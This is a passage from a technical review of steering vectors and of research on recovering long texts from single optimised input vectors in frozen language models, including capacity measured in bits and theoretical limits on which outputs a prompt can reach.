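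Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors from activation differences, using seven types of prompt. All seven moved the model in the intended direction on average, but the effect varied greatly between inputs and was often the opposite of the desired one. Steering worked better when the activation differences from individual training examples pointed in similar directions. When they don't, the model probably has no single direction for the behaviour that averaging could find.

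That result covers only difference-based vectors, so it doesn't show that optimised ones are more reliable. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds qualitatively, based on published work, and gave them the same positive rating for reliability. They rated optimised vectors higher for generalising to new settings, and difference-based ones higher for needing less computing power and data. Their favourable view of difference-based steering is in some tension with the reversals that Braun and colleagues observed.

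Subramani and colleagues optimised the vector and added it at full strength, with no separate factor to adjust. This was enough to recover single sentences, but Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* that the same kind of training does not give effective vectors for steering towards a concept. Methods developed after the 2019 paper vary the strength during training and then search for the best value for each vector, which can mean generating hundreds of answers. Bao and colleagues instead train the strength together with the direction. They add the vector only while the model reads the prompt, because changing every generated token can damage the text. On *AxBench*, these prompt-only vectors did better than vectors added throughout.

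## Recovering long texts from one vector in larger models

### From sentences to passages

The LSTM and GPT-2 experiments used single sentences. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how long a text one vector can encode. They froze a language model, put one trainable vector in front of a text and adjusted the vector with a variant of Adam until the model reproduced the text. With Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion weights, this worked for passages of up to 1,568 tokens, or roughly 1,200 words. *Memory Tokens* (2025) describes almost the same procedure, which stops when the model generates the text exactly or after a maximum number of steps.

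This vector enters the model only once, unlike the LSTM's sentence vector. It takes the place of a first token, like the vectors that Subramani and colleagues put in front of sentences in GPT-2. In Llama-3.1-8B it has 4,096 numbers, as many as the best sentence vector for the largest LSTM.

Kuratov and colleagues scored recovery more leniently than the 2019 paper did. They counted a text length as reached if the model predicted at least 99 per cent of the tokens correctly when given the correct earlier tokens at each position. In the 2019 test, the LSTM had to continue from its own output, including any mistakes.

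*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,568 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B got 99.96 per cent of the tokens right when it received the correct earlier ones, but only 40 per cent when it generated the text freely. The standard deviation was 49 points, as one would expect if about 40 per cent of the texts were recovered whole and the others failed almost from the start. In a related test, almost all the errors were in the first two tokens, where one wrong token causes the model to generate the wrong text from then on.

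Tarasov and colleagues then lengthened each text one token at a time, moving on only once the model got every token right. Llama-3.1-8B then reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens without error in free generation, though the length varied widely between texts. One vector can therefore produce very long passages even under a strict test, with the average about 8 per cent below the original length.

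### A limit in bits

Kuratov and colleagues used three kinds of text: old books that may have been in the models' training data, fan fiction published after training ended, and random words from a list of 100,000. Llama-3.1-8B recovered 1,568 tokens of both the books and the fan fiction, so familiarity with the books does not explain the result. It recovered 792 tokens of random words.

The length in tokens is a poor measure of how much the vector has to supply, because a model can predict some tokens easily without it. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured cross-entropy. A token to which the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. The total cross-entropy of a text is the sum over its tokens. The information gain is the amount by which the vector lowers this total:

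information gain = H(text without the vector) − H(text with the vector)

The table gives the results for four of their models:

| Model | Numbers in the vector | Tokens, books | Tokens, random words | Gain in bits, books | Gain in bits, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 | 65 | 396 | 501 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 139 | 793 | 1,108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
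| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector could recover twice as many tokens from books as from random words, but the information gain was nearly the same. Each model had a threshold in bits and could reproduce a text whose total cross-entropy was below it. For texts above the threshold, the vector removed a roughly constant number of bits, and the remaining uncertainty led to errors.

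Giving each model a single capacity is only an approximation. It fits the Llama models well, but in Pythia-1.4B the gain was 40 per cent higher for random words than for books.

The size of the vector doesn't determine the capacity either. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B both use vectors of 2,048 numbers, yet the Llama vector supplies more than twice as many bits. Kuratov and colleagues suspect that better pretraining lets a model use more of its input vector. This agrees with the 2019 finding that recovery improved as the LSTM trained.

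A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, and even the best model's gain of 4,866 bits is only about 7 per cent of that. The vector takes up somewhat more storage than the 1,568 tokens would as plain text. The "compression" of about 1,500 times refers to the number of token embeddings that one vector replaces, not to storage space.

### The memorisation test of 2019, measured in bits

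Subramani, Bowman and Cho concluded that the vector uses the language model, because the largest LSTM recovered long news sentences but had trouble with random sequences beyond about 25 tokens. They did not measure the sequences in bits, but the figures in their NeurIPS paper allow a rough calculation.

The vocabulary had 20,234 tokens, and the large model's perplexity on news from December 2010 was 48.9. This gives

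- one random token: log₂ 20,234 ≈ 14.3 bits
- one news token: log₂ 48.9 ≈ 5.6 bits
- 25 random tokens: 25 × 14.3 ≈ 358 bits, or about 64 news tokens

The average of 14.3 bits per random token is a minimum. It assumes that the model assigns every token equal probability, and a model that assigns higher probability to English text would need more bits. The real gap between random tokens and news is therefore larger than this calculation suggests.

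If the vector could hold 358 bits and had to supply only the information that the LSTM cannot predict, recovery would fail on random sequences longer than 25 tokens but succeed on news sentences of up to about 64 tokens, which covers nearly all of them. The results of the 2019 experiments were close to this. The LSTM and Llama-3.1-8B vectors both have 4,096 numbers, but by this estimate the Llama vector carries more than ten times as many bits.

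This gap between random tokens and news could arise even if the vector doesn't represent the sentence's meaning. The vector may use the language model only in the sense that it corrects the frozen model's predictions. File compression with a language model works on the same principle, since predictable tokens need fewer bits. When Kuratov and colleagues compressed their texts this way with Pythia-160M, the books shrank by a factor of 6.8 and the random words by only 2.8.

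Kuratov and colleagues concluded that the vector stores information about a particular text independently of the model's knowledge of language. This is compatible with the 2019 conclusion, although the two sound like opposites. The model's knowledge lets the same vector cover about twice as many tokens of English, but the vector still contributes about the same number of bits.

Tarasov and colleagues tested whether such a vector is useful for anything besides reproducing its text. They put the vector in front of the original text in multiple-choice tests of common sense and science. Accuracy fell moderately, even though the original text was still in the input. When the model had to generate its answers, performance collapsed almost entirely. They blocked attention to the vector in different layers and traced the damage to its effects in the early layers.

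These results are evidence against the vector acting as a usable summary, but it may still contain information about meaning. The search optimised it only to make the model recite a text, and making the model recite could disrupt other tasks even if the vector also contains that information.

### How many outputs a prompt can reach

All these lengths depend on how well the optimiser searches. In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (ICML 2026), Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues derived a limit that applies even to a perfect search.

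Their argument starts from the fact that computers store numbers with finite precision. If a model cannot distinguish values less than ε apart, and every number in its input lies between −r and r, each number has at most about 1 + 2r/ε distinguishable values. A prompt of m vectors with d numbers each then has at most

N = (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

distinguishable versions. If the model always picks the most probable next token, each version leads to one output, so the model can reach at most N outputs.

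With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vⁿ possible sequences of n tokens. Once Vⁿ is larger than N, there are not enough prompts to go round, and some sequences are out of reach. This happens when

n > m × d × ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V

Beyond that length, the share of sequences the model can reach is at most N/Vⁿ. Each additional token divides this maximum by V, about 50,000 for the Pythia models, so almost every sequence a few tokens past that length is unreachable.

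The formula also implies that the threshold grows in proportion to the number of vectors. Meyer and colleagues tested this by optimising one to five vectors per text and letting the model generate freely, counting only exact copies as successes. The success rate stayed high up to a certain length, then dropped sharply. The length at which it crossed 50 per cent grew almost linearly with the number of vectors. They report a slope of about 137 tokens per vector for Pythia-1B in their conference slides.

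With the paper's values for Pythia-1B (d = 2,048, V = 50,304, r = 65.68 and ε = 1/1,024), the formula gives a theoretical limit of about 2,234 tokens per vector, 16 times the slope in the slides. The paper reports a ratio of only 7.8 for books. The difference may be due to the kind of text, which the slides don't specify.

More realistic assumptions about which internal states occur, and how many of them lead to each token, reduced the ratio to between 4.6 and 10.8 across seven models. The models still fail well before the limit, and counting alone can't explain exactly where they fail. The optimiser may miss some solutions, and many different prompts may lead to the same output.

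The same reasoning applies to the 2019 sentence vectors. If each of the 4,096 numbers takes 32 bits, there are at most 2^131,072 different vectors, and beam search produces one output from each. At 14.3 bits per token, the possible sequences of any length above about 9,200 tokens outnumber the vectors. Vectors of this size therefore cannot recover arbitrary texts of unlimited length, however good the model or the search.

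Ordinary sentences are far below this limit. Even thirty random tokens need only about 430 of the 131,072 bits, and thirty tokens of news need fewer. The theorem allows a vector for every such sentence but does not guarantee that one exists, so recovery experiments are still necessary. It also covers every possible string of tokens, and nearly all of these are gibberish. Even if a large share of strings is unreachable, that share may include little text that anyone would want to write.

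Adding vectors raises the limit. Kuratov and colleagues recovered 7,168 tokens with 16 vectors in Llama-3.2-1B, slightly less than 16 times the 512 tokens that one vector allowed. Meyer and colleagues also prove that the number of outputs is finite for prompts of any length, but this proof needs a stronger assumption: that a model can't distinguish two prompts, even very long ones, if the overall distributions of their vectors are similar enough.

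### The gap between optimised vectors and encoders

Finding one of these vectors by optimisation took up to 20 minutes for a long text and a large model. Trained encoders need only a single pass but fit far less text into each vector. According to Kuratov and colleagues, encoders had losslessly compressed only about 10 tokens into each vector, compared with about 1,500 for optimisation.

One disadvantage of an encoder is that it outputs a vector without checking whether the model can reproduce the text from it, whereas an optimiser measures the remaining error at every step. In *GradMem*, Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues (2026) tried a compromise by training a shared starting point for the vector, so that one or two optimisation steps would be enough to adapt it to a new text.

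With GradMem, Llama-3.2-3B could reproduce about 32 tokens at 99 per cent accuracy from one vector written in two optimisation steps. Reading the vector required only the model's original weights, but writing it relied on additional trained weights. Full optimisation, with up to 5,000 steps, had reached 1,024 tokens with the same model. GradMem is much faster, but it handles only about 3 per cent as many tokens.

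GradMem also needs the text it will reproduce, because it computes its steps from the errors it makes on that text. It can still store a document and answer questions about it later, but like the 2019 search, it cannot help with translation.

Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, found that the vectors inside ordinary language models contain relatively little of their input, regardless of how much data and computing power went into training, while networks trained to regenerate their input kept nearly all of it. A developer therefore probably can't get a good encoder just by using the internal states of an existing language model.

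### Whether the solutions for one text lie together

An encoder is easier to train if all the vectors that work for one text lie close together. GPT-2's steering vectors did form such clusters, but in 2025 Kuratov and colleagues found that vectors for the same passage were often no more similar than vectors for different passages. They used 64-token passages from government reports and repeated the search from different random starts. On the straight line between two vectors for the same passage, the model always made errors at some point.

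Tarasov and colleagues likewise found that searches from the same starting point with different learning rates could end at nearly perpendicular vectors. In a 1,000-token example, the region of near-perfect reconstruction around the solution shrank as the text grew. This shrinkage may partly explain the contrast with GPT-2, where the clusters came from single sentences. But the GPT-2 vectors were also inserted at a middle layer instead of the input, and none of these experiments separates the effect of text length from that of the insertion layer.

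Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, used a different method and found a more orderly space. They filled the model's whole input with one copy of a vector, e, followed by copies of a second vector, m. The model then predicted all the tokens in one pass, without seeing any earlier ones. Llama-3.1-8B produced up to 724 tokens of book text, and 512 tokens of random words, with at least 99 per cent correct. With only one vector, Llama-3.2-1B failed even on two-token texts.

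The advantage of books over random words is smaller here than when the model generates token by token, about 1.4 times instead of twice. One would expect this if the frozen model helps mainly by predicting each token from the previous ones, though the tested lengths were too far apart for a precise comparison.

For these vectors, two solutions for the same text were almost always closer than solutions for different texts. The model did not reproduce the text all along the straight line between two solutions, but it did along a curve that Mezentsev and Oseledets found, which was at most 1.2 times as long. They took this as a reason to hope that an encoder could be built. One difficulty is that an encoder trained on several solutions for one text may produce their average, which can fall outside the curved region where the model reproduces the text.

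Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026), in *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, tried to make the space more regular by pulling e towards the vector that an existing sentence encoder gives for the same text. A weak pull left the two vectors almost unrelated, and a strong one badly damaged the reconstruction. Requiring only that similar texts get similar vectors worked better and preserved reconstruction accuracy. However, they tested this by optimising vectors for known texts, and left a network that predicts the vectors to future work.
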